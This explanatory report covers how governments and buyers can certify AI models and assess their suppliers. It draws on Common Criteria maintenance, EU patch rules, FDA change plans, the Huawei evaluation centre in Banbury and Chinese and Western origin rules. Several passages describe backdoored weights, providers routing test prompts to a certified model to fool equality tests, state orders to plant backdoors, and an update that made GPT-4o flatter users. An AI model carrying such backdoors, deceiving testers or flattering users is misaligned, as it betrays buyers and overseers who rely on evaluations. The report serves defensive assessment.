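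One of the tests counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. Call this count k. If x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, and y and y′ are answers from the service, the test estimates

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E stands for the average over many pairs. If both sources have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. If the service has a different model, its answers will usually resemble each other more than they resemble the trusted copy's, which makes the result positive. Small samples also produce values slightly above zero by chance, so the tester compares the result with what two samples from the trusted copy would give.

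With about ten answers per prompt, a test of this kind detected a typical alteration, such as compression or fine-tuning, 77 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of them gave answers with a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta had released. If the false-alarm rate was 5 percent, chance would explain only one or two of these. The result doesn't show why the services differed. Some may have compressed the weights to save money, and others may have made a mistake in the chat template.

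*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same method to three shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models. In one of them, the supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from the official models on competition mathematics and difficult science questions. A separate fingerprinting method gave broadly similar results. But the paper warns that passing the test doesn't prove that a service provides the right model, since the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

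This limitation matters a great deal for backdoors. If a provider installs new weights that differ only in a backdoor, and no test prompt contains the trigger, the test will flag the service no more often than it would flag an honest one. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the certified model, while sending all other prompts to a different model.

For a closed model, the customer has no trusted copy to compare with. The laboratory could save several thousand of the model's answers during the evaluation, and customers could later compare new answers with them. That should catch an ordinary replacement of the weights. It would catch an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter users only if the prompts included the kind of personal conversation in which the flattery appeared.

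### Flaw remediation and assurance continuity

The Common Criteria have requirements for what happens after a sale, but vendors choose whether to claim them. The flaw remediation requirements, ALC_FLR, cover the developer's procedures for handling reported flaws. NIAP, which runs the Common Criteria scheme in the United States, says in its *Assurance Package for Flaw Remediation* (2024) that continuing maintenance is critical for protecting against new attacks and flaws that product changes may introduce.

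ALC_FLR has three levels. The lowest requires the developer to track reported flaws and tell users about corrections. ALC_FLR.2, which Huawei claimed for MindSpore, adds a way for users to report flaws and safeguards against corrections that introduce new flaws. ALC_FLR.3 also requires the developer to respond promptly and notify registered users automatically. The evaluator can check that these procedures exist, but can't know how well the developer will follow them in three years. The developer of an AI model would also have to decide what counts as a flaw, since a model that writes a weak password check in 2 percent of its answers may be working about as well as its developer expected.

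Even a prompt notice may not reach everyone. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes the case of ROCA, a weakness in how some certified chips generated encryption keys. In June 2017 an affected Austrian company sent a memo about it to all EU member states. The memo named two products and the company that had integrated the chips, but not the chips' manufacturer. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty software library, and the government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before an election with online voting. The developer of a popular open-weight model with a serious flaw would have similar trouble reaching users of fine-tuned copies with other names.

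Assurance continuity is the name for the rules on keeping a certificate valid when a product changes. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the board that develops the Common Criteria, provides three procedures:

- Maintenance is for minor changes. The developer writes an impact analysis, and if the certification body agrees that the change hardly affects assurance, the certificate also applies to the new version. The laboratory doesn't repeat its tests, except where the developer has changed its own working environment.
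- Re-evaluation is for major changes. A laboratory examines the changed product, reuses whatever earlier results still apply, and the new version gets its own certificate.
- Re-assessment is for a product that hasn't changed while attack methods have. The same laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis.

Maintenance can normally continue for two years after certification. It covers only the effect of the change, so it provides no assurance against attacks discovered since the evaluation. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) explains that Sweden now follows a newer edition from February 2024, which still distinguishes between maintenance and re-evaluation.

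Under the rules, whether a change is minor depends on its effect on the evidence. CCDB gives a change to the source code of an EAL1 product as an example of a minor change, because the evaluator never sees the source code at that level. By the same logic, a vendor whose evidence included nothing about the weights might argue that new weights were a minor change. A certification body should reject that argument if the certified functions depend on the model's behaviour, but the argument would be easier to make for vendors with less evidence.

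If the weights were part of the target of evaluation, new ones would almost certainly count as a major change. The laboratory could also reuse less of its earlier work than usual. When genua alters one module of its firewall, a laboratory can reuse its results for the rest. Further training can alter every weight in a model at once, so the laboratory could not assume that any part still behaves as before. It could still reuse its audits of the developer's sites and its review of the delivery process.

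The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users shows the weakness of leaving the impact analysis to the developer. If GPT-4o had been a certified product, OpenAI could honestly have submitted an analysis listing several harmless-looking changes and good test results. CCDB warns that minor changes can together have a major effect, but the certification body would have had to suspect this from documents that OpenAI wrote. CCDB also assumes that certification bodies have "an appropriate level of trust in the developer" and in its evidence. That assumption removes much of the value of certificate maintenance if the buyer's main worry is that a state can give the developer orders.

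### Rules for patches

A developer who fixes a security flaw usually wants customers to install the fix at once, while a laboratory needs weeks or months to evaluate it. In the meantime, customers can use the certified version with a known flaw or a repaired version that no laboratory has examined. In 2023, ISO/IEC published a technical specification for this problem, TS 9569. It adds a requirement, ALC_PAM, under which the original evaluation includes the developer's process for making patches.

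The developer has to state when it will release a patch, how it will test the patch and when support will end. For each patch, it writes a report on the flaws, the changes and their effect on security. The evaluator examines these procedures, including who approves a release and who can use the signing keys. These details would be useful in assessing a developer under foreign influence, but they describe the company's rules, not what its staff would do under pressure. The laboratory doesn't test the patched product.

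TS 9569 allows a patch to replace an entire software product, so in principle a developer could deliver new weights as a patch. It also requires the product's identification to change when a patch becomes active. A provider that replaced a model's weights without changing the model's name or version number would break this rule.

The EU's certification scheme, the EUCC, lets a vendor include its patch process in the certification, according to the scheme's 2024 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws. The vendor can then install three kinds of patch and has five working days to take the next step.

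| Kind of patch | What the vendor does within five working days | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| It affects only functions outside the target of evaluation | Reports it to the certification body | It stays the same |
| It makes a minor change that the vendor determined in advance | Sends it to the laboratory for review | The certification body takes steps to update it |
| It fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Sends it to the laboratory for re-evaluation, and may install it in the meantime | The certification body begins work on the changed product |

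The procedure for critical vulnerabilities is sensible, because fixing a hole that attackers are exploiting shouldn't have to wait for paperwork. The rule for functions outside the target is more worrying for AI. On a plain reading, a vendor that certifies an application but leaves the weights out of the target could replace the whole model, report this within five working days and keep the same certificate. This would require the laboratory to have already accepted that changes outside the target can't affect the security of the part inside it.

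When the target of evaluation includes the model's weights, the procedure offers little help with ordinary releases. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines a major change as one that "may adversely impact the assurance" in the certificate, which is broad enough to cover almost any retraining. One example it lists is a change that fixes an exploitable vulnerability. A developer that releases a somewhat better model every few months, with no critical flaw to fix, would need a re-evaluation each time.

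### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get certain changes approved in advance. Its December 2024 guidance on devices with AI describes a predetermined change control plan with three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

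For example, a plan for software that detects bleeding in brain scans could let the manufacturer retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, as long as the software still finds at least 95 percent of the bleeds in a fixed test set. If the retrained version finds only 93 percent, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The plan also wouldn't cover turning the software into a tumour detector, because that would be a different use.

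Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must be assessed again after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn while in use, changes that the provider determined beforehand and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

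Developers therefore benefit from planning changes ahead under both approaches, but the two differ in who reviews the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, so the list of planned changes may never have had outside approval. Nobody has much experience with the EU's approach, since the duties for high-risk systems were postponed and don't apply yet.

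General-purpose models come under different rules. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties. Their rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Very few fine-tuned models would reach that threshold. It may be a fair way to assign duties, but it doesn't measure security risk, because fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of that computing power can install a backdoor.

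OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If a laboratory spent six weeks testing each one, as SGS Brightsight did for MindSpore's two security functions, the testing would take 30 weeks of that year. An approved plan would avoid most of this delay for changes with a clear measure of success. For example, a developer could commit to releasing a compressed version of a model only if its refusals and the security of the code it writes stay within stated limits of the original's. Much of that testing could run automatically in a day or so.

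The FDA's approach is a poor fit for a new generation of a model, because it works best when a device has one narrow job and the manufacturer can say in advance what might go wrong. A new language model may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't, such as operate a computer for hours, and the old plan would contain no tests for them. OpenAI's evaluations missed the flattery for much the same reason, though that update wasn't a new generation.

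A plan of this kind also does little against a dishonest developer, which could put a backdoor in the weights and still pass every test in the plan. If a buyer is worried about this, the plan would have to require the developer to send each new set of weights to the laboratory before release. The laboratory could then run the agreed tests, repeat its search for backdoors and publish the new hashes. This would require a permanent arrangement between the laboratory and the developer, and some releases would still be delayed.

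### The risk of never updating

A buyer could avoid these problems by downloading the certified version and refusing all updates, but figures from conventional products suggest that this could leave the buyer with flaws discovered after certification. Janovsky and colleagues checked the names of 5,356 certified products against the US government's vulnerability database and found at least one known vulnerability for 362 of them. They found that 59 percent of the matched vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified, a figure Bakhtina rounded to six in ten in her interview with Zorz.

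The method has limits. The researchers checked a sample of 100 products by hand and found that 89 percent of the matches were correct. They left out smartcards because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database, and some of the other products without a match may have unreported flaws. The disclosure date also doesn't show when a flaw arose. Many of these flaws were probably already in the product during the evaluation, and the laboratory either missed them or wasn't examining that part.

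The other 41 percent were public before certification. Some of these may have been impossible to exploit in the evaluated configuration. But Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates closely and found that one vendor had taken until three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that were public before it. Another update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to keep it switched off. In several more, a vulnerability was argued to be outside the target of evaluation, for reasons given in a report that isn't public.

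A higher assurance level wouldn't remove the need for updates either. The study found that products with higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but it found no clear evidence that they had fewer.

No comparable figures exist for certified AI models, because no certified target includes trained weights. The inference software is ordinary software, and there is no reason to expect it to have fewer flaws than other programs. A buyer can update it and keep the same weights. The update changes the certified configuration, but the buyer can run the old and new software side by side and use an equality test to check whether the model's answers have changed.

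The weights can also become less safe over time. Attackers find new ways around a model's safeguards, and a coding model may keep recommending a software package after researchers have found a serious flaw in it. Only the developer is likely to have the data and computing power to repair the model thoroughly. Users can fine-tune the model or put a filter in front of it, but no laboratory will have evaluated the new configuration.

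The developer may also stop providing fixes. In May 2026 Claudia Plattner, the president of Germany's BSI, told members of the Bundestag in a closed meeting that several Chinese vendors had stopped updating some of their open models. She thought this might mean that they were no longer going to develop their models openly. Investor.bg, a Bulgarian news site, attributes the remark to three unnamed lawmakers who spoke to Politico, and doesn't name the vendors or the models. The remark doesn't apply to every Chinese developer, since Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next a few months later.

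A developer may fix a problem only in the next generation of a model, which doesn't help users of the older one. The new model has different weights and needs its own evaluation. Open weights keep working if the developer stops supporting them or a state cuts off access to its companies' services. Some providers of hosted models offer dated versions that they promise not to change, but they usually retire these after a while. The customer then has to move to a newer version, even if a laboratory hasn't finished evaluating it.

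## What an evaluation of the product leaves open about the supplier

Even if a laboratory correctly finds nothing wrong with a model, the buyer can end up with an unsafe one, because the laboratory examined only the files that existed on a particular day. The developer continues to release new versions and run servers, and it remains subject to the laws of the country it works in.

Suppose the ministry buys a certified coding assistant that has no backdoor. Two years later, the developer's government tells the developer to put one into the next update. The original evaluation was correct, but it didn't cover the update. The developer's government could also demand records of what the ministry's staff typed into a hosted model, learn of a flaw before the ministry does, or have the service switched off. Running an open-weight model on the ministry's own machines avoids most of these risks as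 long as the ministry installs nothing new, though the developer's government may still learn of a flaw first.

### What Chinese law asks of a company

Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) obliges any organisation or citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep what they learn of it secret. Intelligence agencies may also require "necessary support, assistance or cooperation" from them, according to a summary by China Justice Observer, a legal information site. A developer that had received such a request couldn't lawfully tell the laboratory evaluating its product, so if asked, it would answer "no" whether or not it had received one.

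Lawyers disagree about how far these duties go. In 2018 two partners at the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, acting for Huawei, told the US telecoms regulator that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to order a manufacturer to plant backdoors. They relied partly on limits in the law, such as the phrase "in accordance with the law". Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that such limits mean little unless a company can enforce them in an independent court. Jeremy Daum of Yale thinks foreign commentators read too much into Article 7, but also that its wording hardly matters, because the state has other ways to pressure a company.

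Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, calls the law's obligations ill-defined and open-ended, and describes the law as a move from defence to offence. Some readings go further than the text. In a Canadian parliamentary committee (record on openparliament.ca), a questioner said the law compels all Chinese nationals "at home and abroad" to collaborate, and quoted Article 10. That article allows intelligence agencies to work inside and outside China. It doesn't require an engineer living in Toronto to obey them, though an engineer with family in China might feel little freedom to refuse.

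Clarke's and Daum's arguments are more useful to a buyer than the dispute over wording. If they are right, a narrow reading of the law gives little protection, and amending it wouldn't give much more. A buyer can conclude that a developer would struggle to resist an order without showing that it has ever received one. This conclusion is a judgement about risk and isn't evidence about any particular model.

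Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies that supply network products to report a newly discovered flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also bar anyone from passing details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, whose staff had found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library, and told its American maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

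The rules have an ordinary purpose, since a government needs to know about flaws to protect its own networks. They also mean that Chinese officials may know of a flaw in a product before foreign customers have a patch. A bug in an AI model's inference software is plainly a vulnerability, but it's unclear whether the rules would also cover a phrase that makes the model write insecure code.

Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a recent case in which the Chinese developer Z.ai published a list of vulnerabilities found by its model GLM-5.3, all of which it said were already public. The list then disappeared from Z.ai's website, which now refers to state vulnerability databases for future findings. China's 2025 rules on security incidents require companies to report serious ones to the authorities, but not to the public. Colville notes that the US has no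 comprehensive federal duty of public disclosure either. American developers have recently disclosed incidents anyway, but buyers of Chinese models have less reason to expect such disclosure.

The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that Chinese laws may compel Chinese employees of American firms in China to assist with intelligence work. An American developer with a research office in Shanghai therefore has some of the same exposure as a Chinese developer.

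### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US government to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Its other models stayed available.

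The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a jailbreak, and argued that the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's account. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The government hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders judge the dispute.

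Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that some "trusted" American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and access began to return the next day. The department acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

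The order shows how quickly a state can change what a supplier delivers. If a laboratory had certified Fable 5 on 11 June, every statement in the certificate would still have been true on 13 June, when no customer could use the model. A Chinese intelligence request differs from the order because it might secretly alter a service instead of taking it away. Anthropic could also announce the order on the day it arrived and criticise it in public, which a Chinese company that received an intelligence request could not do.

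Democratic governments have also tried to make suppliers change their products. In early 2025, press reports revealed that the UK had secretly ordered Apple to make encrypted cloud backups accessible to the authorities. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users instead. Such orders usually have more legal supervision than Chinese ones, but a foreign customer has no vote and often little standing in court.

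European officials quickly drew conclusions from the American order. On 7 July the European Commission published an action plan that includes "contingency measures" in case a provider or a foreign government cuts off access to a model, according to Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI*. The Commission also planned guidance to help large institutions get access to advanced models. According to the Swiss financial site cash.ch, the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe couldn't rely solely on foreign products for capabilities critical to its security.

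Jürgen Seitz, a German professor of AI for digital media, argued in a magazine article that Europe should run Chinese open models on European servers until it has its own. Chinese state media promoted the article. Following his advice would protect Europe from suddenly losing a model it had already downloaded. It wouldn't guarantee access to later models, because Lingua Sinica cites a Reuters report that Beijing had invited AI companies to discuss limits on overseas access to their models.

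### Huawei's evaluation centre in Banbury

The UK spent a decade trying to use Huawei's equipment safely while distrusting the Chinese state, which has authority over the company. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Its staff examined the source code and hardware of products that British telecoms companies used.

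Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, which would normally make the centre hard to trust, so the government tried to compensate. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The intelligence agency GCHQ, and from 2016 its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), led the government's dealings with HCSEC and had the final say on its programme of work. From 2014, a member of GCHQ's board chaired an Oversight Board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether HCSEC could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, but they did not assess the quality of its technical work.

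The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) reports that between 34 and about 40 people completed 42 product evaluations and four studies of whole network deployments in 2019. The centre aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. This is much more continuous attention than a Common Criteria laboratory gives a product, and the work also covered networks as operators had actually built them.

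The centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to affect the whole country, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details while operators protected themselves, as it did in 2019. Under Chinese rules that came into force in 2021, Huawei would presumably have had to pass such a report to a Chinese ministry within two days.

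### Matching the equipment to the code

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. HCSEC could review every line of the source code and still learn nothing useful if the binaries in British networks came from different code. So the NCSC wanted repeatable builds, which would let HCSEC compile the source code itself and compare the result with the installed binary. Huawei would have to explain any difference. The NCSC intended this check for every product version in use, according to a passage of the 2018 report quoted by the trade site Commsrisk.

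HCSEC first tried to rebuild a full Huawei product from source code in 2011. It failed because Huawei's delivery team had sent only the code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised complete code and build environments. The 2018 work confirmed that the rebuilt version of one product matched the version Huawei supplied, and by the end of 2019 HCSEC had verified eight builds. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that this gave confidence that HCSEC had inspected those specific products, but complained that each match was "a bespoke project" when it should have been a routine result of how Huawei made software. Huawei promised routine matches for all British carrier products from December 2020.

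It thus took about eight years to get from the first attempt to eight builds, with a cooperating supplier and vetted staff. Meanwhile, the number of versions grew, and in 2019 HCSEC had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. Huawei said all five came from a global product line but provided no evidence, so HCSEC couldn't use work by evaluators in other countries.

### "Limited assurance"

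The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* advised that any risks to national security from Huawei's role had been "sufficiently mitigated". The *2018 Annual Report* could give "only limited assurance" that they could be sufficiently mitigated in the long term. The Board used similar words in 2019 and 2020.

The main reason was poor engineering. HCSEC found default passwords, memory errors in functions that anyone on the network could reach, and old, unmaintained components. In 2019 it found critical flaws in equipment for home and office connections. Huawei fixed them, but the fix added a command that switched off other protections. Many circuit boards also ran an operating system that was about to lose normal support, and only 17 percent had been replaced or updated by the end of that year.

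The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused these defects. Li and Soo report in the *South China Morning Post* that the 2019 findings also ruled it out. This conclusion applies only to the defects that HCSEC found, though people sometimes quote it as if it cleared Huawei of having backdoors. A state wouldn't have to add a backdoor to equipment with so many ordinary security flaws, which the NCSC pointed out a range of attackers could exploit.

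"Limited assurance" was a judgement about a supplier, based on years of evidence from its products. The board could say which flaws existed and how to manage them in equipment already installed, but not that Huawei would build the next generation any better. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) praises Huawei's progress on particular problems, including the old circuit boards and another eight matching builds, but finds no overall improvement towards the quality the NCSC expected.

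### The decision to remove Huawei

In January 2020 the government still planned to let Huawei supply a limited share of Britain's 5G networks, provided that HCSEC continued its work. On 14 July it reversed this and said operators must stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and remove what they had by the end of 2027.

The change followed a tightening of US export rules in May 2020 and was not prompted by any discovery in Banbury. Under the new rules, factories abroad could no longer use American technology to make chips for Huawei without a licence, so Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components. The HCSEC Oversight Board records the NCSC's stated concern that it and HCSEC might no longer be able to provide sufficient assurance for some products. The American government had also been pressing the British government to exclude Huawei for well over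 a year, so this concern may not have been the only reason for the change.

American sanctions affected the evaluators as well. The US had put Huawei's British subsidiary, which owned HCSEC, on its trade blacklist, and this delayed some of the tools and equipment the centre needed. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that wasn't on the list. A laboratory for AI models could face similar delays if it relied on American chips to examine a blacklisted developer's product.

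### What corresponds to source code in an AI model

A government could set up a similar centre for an AI developer, but the staff would receive different materials.

| At HCSEC | Closest counterpart for an AI model | What the comparison would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training code, training data and settings | How the developer meant to produce the weights |
| Build environment | Training software, hardware and random seed | Whether anyone could repeat the training |
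| Installed binary | Weights, with their template and inference software | Which files the customer runs |
| Rebuilding the binary and comparing it | Repeating the training, in full or between saved checkpoints | Whether the stated data and code produced these weights |
| Reading the code to find out what it does | None | – |

HCSEC's method would work with little change for the inference software and the chat template, which are ordinary code. Part of the job is easier for the weights than it was in Banbury, because a laboratory that tests open weights is already testing the file that customers run, and a hash can confirm this in minutes. All users of a release can also check that they have the same file, so laboratories in different countries could share their work, which HCSEC couldn't do.

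Repeating the training is much harder than compiling a program. It could take months on thousands of chips, so a laboratory would more realistically repeat only selected stretches between checkpoints, as in proof of learning.

Even if an AI laboratory repeated a model's training exactly, it would be worse off than HCSEC. When HCSEC matched a binary to its source, it connected the installed product to code its analysts could read, where they could find a default password and see what it opened. The AI laboratory would have a second copy of the same unreadable weights, and would still have to search the data and the model for a backdoor.

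### Europe's rules for suppliers

In January 2020, when the UK was still relying on HCSEC, the EU agreed on the 5G toolbox, a set of recommended measures for mobile networks that includes a way to judge suppliers. Governments using it assess how likely a non-EU state is to interfere with a supplier, for example because the two have close ties or the state's laws lack democratic checks. They also assess the quality of the supplier's products and whether it can keep delivering them. A government can then keep a high-risk supplier out of sensitive parts of the network without having found a fault in its equipment.

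Countries didn't have to follow the toolbox, and many were slow to do so. By June 2023, ten member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude suppliers. The European Commission's proposal of 20 January 2026 to revise the Cybersecurity Act would make removal from mobile networks mandatory (Help Net Security, *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains*, 2026). *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026) calls this the natural next step after the toolbox.

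Under the original proposal, the Commission could designate a whole country as a cybersecurity concern and classify suppliers under that country's control as high-risk. Those suppliers would automatically lose access to EU funding, standard-setting and public procurement, according to Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence*. Organisations in critical sectors might also have to remove equipment they had bought lawfully. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) puts the deadline for mobile networks at 36 months after a list of high-risk suppliers is published.

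It is less clear whether high-risk suppliers could still get certificates. The proposal also reforms EU certification, which would remain voluntary and could cover a company's overall security as well as its products. Neither Mondaq nor Help Net Security mentions a bar on certificates for these suppliers, but both articles are summaries and could have omitted one. If the suppliers remain eligible, a product could have a valid certificate while operators are legally required to remove it. If they are barred, a product might lack a certificate only because of its supplier's origin, and a buyer could no longer infer anything about the product from a missing certificate.

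In May 2026 several member states asked whether the EU has the power to make such decisions. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice had recently written, in the *Elisa Eesti* case, that only member states can decide what their national security requires. The Netherlands warned about retaliation, and China called the proposal blatant protectionism.

In late November 2026 Politico reported that national governments had dropped the power to designate countries. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *ΕΕ* (2026), relays that the EU could still ban or remove particular companies' technology, and would consider "non-technical risks" from foreign states when assessing each sector. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, also describes the change as reported, not final. The revision isn't law, and the European Parliament must also agree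 to the text.

Under this version, a Chinese AI developer wouldn't become high-risk just because it is Chinese. Officials would have to make a case against the company, and probably also decide that AI models are a critical asset in the sector concerned. This process is fairer to suppliers but slower, so a developer may be missing from the list only because nobody has assessed it yet.

### American limits on Chinese AI

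American restrictions at first applied mostly to governments' own use. In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices, and several federal agencies, including the Navy and NASA, told their staff not to use it. The defence authorisation act for 2026 directed the Defense Department to remove AI made by DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, from its systems.

A ban on DeepSeek's app mainly protects what people type into it, because the app sends their text to servers in China. Running the open weights on an American server avoids that transfer, and whether a device ban also covers this use depends on its wording. The defence act covers AI from the named developer, including the weights, wherever they run.

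The Commerce Department's trade blacklist has included Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, since 2025, according to Lingua Sinica. The list restricts what American companies may sell to Zhipu. It doesn't by itself forbid them from downloading Zhipu's models, though people often cite it as if it did.

Private companies, meanwhile, have continued to adopt Chinese models. From early February 2026, Chinese models received more than 30 percent of US firms' weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, up from 11 percent the previous year. Lingua Sinica takes these figures from CNBC, which names lower prices as the main reason. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical of American companies, but a great deal of use clearly falls outside the rules for government devices.

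### China's "secure and reliable" assessment

China also evaluates suppliers, and openly does so together with their products. Its "secure and reliable" assessment covers processors, operating systems, databases and the main control chips in printers. On 26 May 2026 the two state bodies in charge added a category for AI chips and approved nine, all domestic. They include Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910 and two chips from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head.

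According to UDN's *大陸9款國產AI晶片通過安全測評 寒武紀未在列*, the assessors examine the developer's core technology, security safeguards and ability to continue developing the product, from design and production to supply and repairs. Companies apply voluntarily, the assessment should take no more than 90 working days, and the result is valid for three years. The nine AI chips that passed all received level I.

This approach considers whether the supplier can keep delivering, which a Common Criteria certificate mostly leaves out. A chip can pass every test and still be a bad choice for a ministry if foreign sanctions could stop its production next year. Huawei's trouble with American export rules shows why Chinese officials would want to check for that risk.

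The list also serves industrial policy. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* describes it as a de facto catalogue for government agencies and state-owned companies, under a long-running campaign to replace Western technology. Two prominent Chinese chipmakers, Cambricon and Kunlunxin, are missing, though they may not have applied. An American manufacturer would also have reason to hesitate before applying, because it might be giving its design details to an intelligence service. Western researchers have linked the lead body, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, to China's Ministry of State Security.

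### For and against judging suppliers by origin

The case for origin rules is that they cover a risk no laboratory can test. An evaluator can't examine an order that a government hasn't given or an update that the developer hasn't written. But a buyer can ask who could give such an order, whether a court could stop it and whether the developer could disclose it. The answers change slowly and apply to every version of a model. They can also justify raising or lowering a buyer's initial estimate of how likely a model is to have a backdoor.

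China's government objects that such judgements are arbitrary. At a World Trade Organization meeting in June 2026, it asked the EU to delete or rewrite the provisions on countries of concern, high-risk suppliers and "non-technical risks", according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). A spokesperson for China's trade promotion agency later said the rules would shut suppliers out of 18 critical sectors and go beyond what security requires, as Global Times' *Chinese businesses warn EU's proposed cybersecurity and industrial bills violate WTO rules* (2026) reports.

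The complaint is partly right, but it would be more convincing if China's own procurement catalogue weren't part of a campaign to replace foreign products. A supplier can fix a bug but can't change where it was founded, and a domestic competitor gains from the exclusion whether or not the risk is real. Trade concerns can also lead governments not to exclude a supplier. The EU's governments reportedly dropped the country designation for fear of Chinese retaliation, shortly after a deal with China on electric cars. Neither the fear of retaliation nor the deal is relevant to how likely Beijing is to give orders to a developer.

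Origin rules also work badly for products that people can copy and alter. A ban on Chinese publishers can miss an American model built on Chinese weights, particularly if its publisher obscures the lineage. The China Media Project, a research group, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the political guidance in them. In one example, a version of DeepSeek retrained in India wouldn't answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. A rule could cover the weights and everything derived from them, but someone would then have to trace each model's ancestry. It might also ban a heavily altered model even though the original developer could no longer change it if ordered to.

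A developer in a trusted country can still have untrustworthy staff. The American order of June 2026 shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, including any who had worked on the models for years, but an American employee with debts or a grievance could have sold the weights or tampered with the training data. A domestic developer can also train its model on poisoned web pages or lose its signing key to a foreign thief. Controls on who can change the weights, and records of who did, address these risks in any country, and a laboratory can at least check whether those controls and records exist.

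## Limiting the harm from behaviour that no evaluation has excluded

A buyer can limit the harm a backdoor could do without knowing whether the model has one. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, warns in its *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024) that an untrusted provider could train a model to react unexpectedly to a particular query. ANSSI suggests auditing the model or keeping it out of critical applications. Since an audit can miss a backdoor, much of the protection has to come from ordinary security engineering around the model.

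### Running the model in isolation

Running an open-weight model on one's own machines keeps the provider from seeing the prompts, replacing the weights or switching the service off. But a backdoor in the weights works just as well on those machines.

The download can also contain ordinary malicious code. Some older model files use pickle, a format that can run commands when software loads the file. ANSSI recommends forbidding pickle and using formats such as safetensors, which keep the model's numbers separate from executable code. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, advises organisations to inspect a downloaded model in a separate zone before bringing it onto their normal network.

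The next step is to block outbound connections. The NSA recommends firewalls with allow lists, which block connections to any destination not on the list. For a coding assistant on its own server, the list can be almost empty. Such a list would have stopped the upload to Beijing that Cohere reported, whatever its cause.

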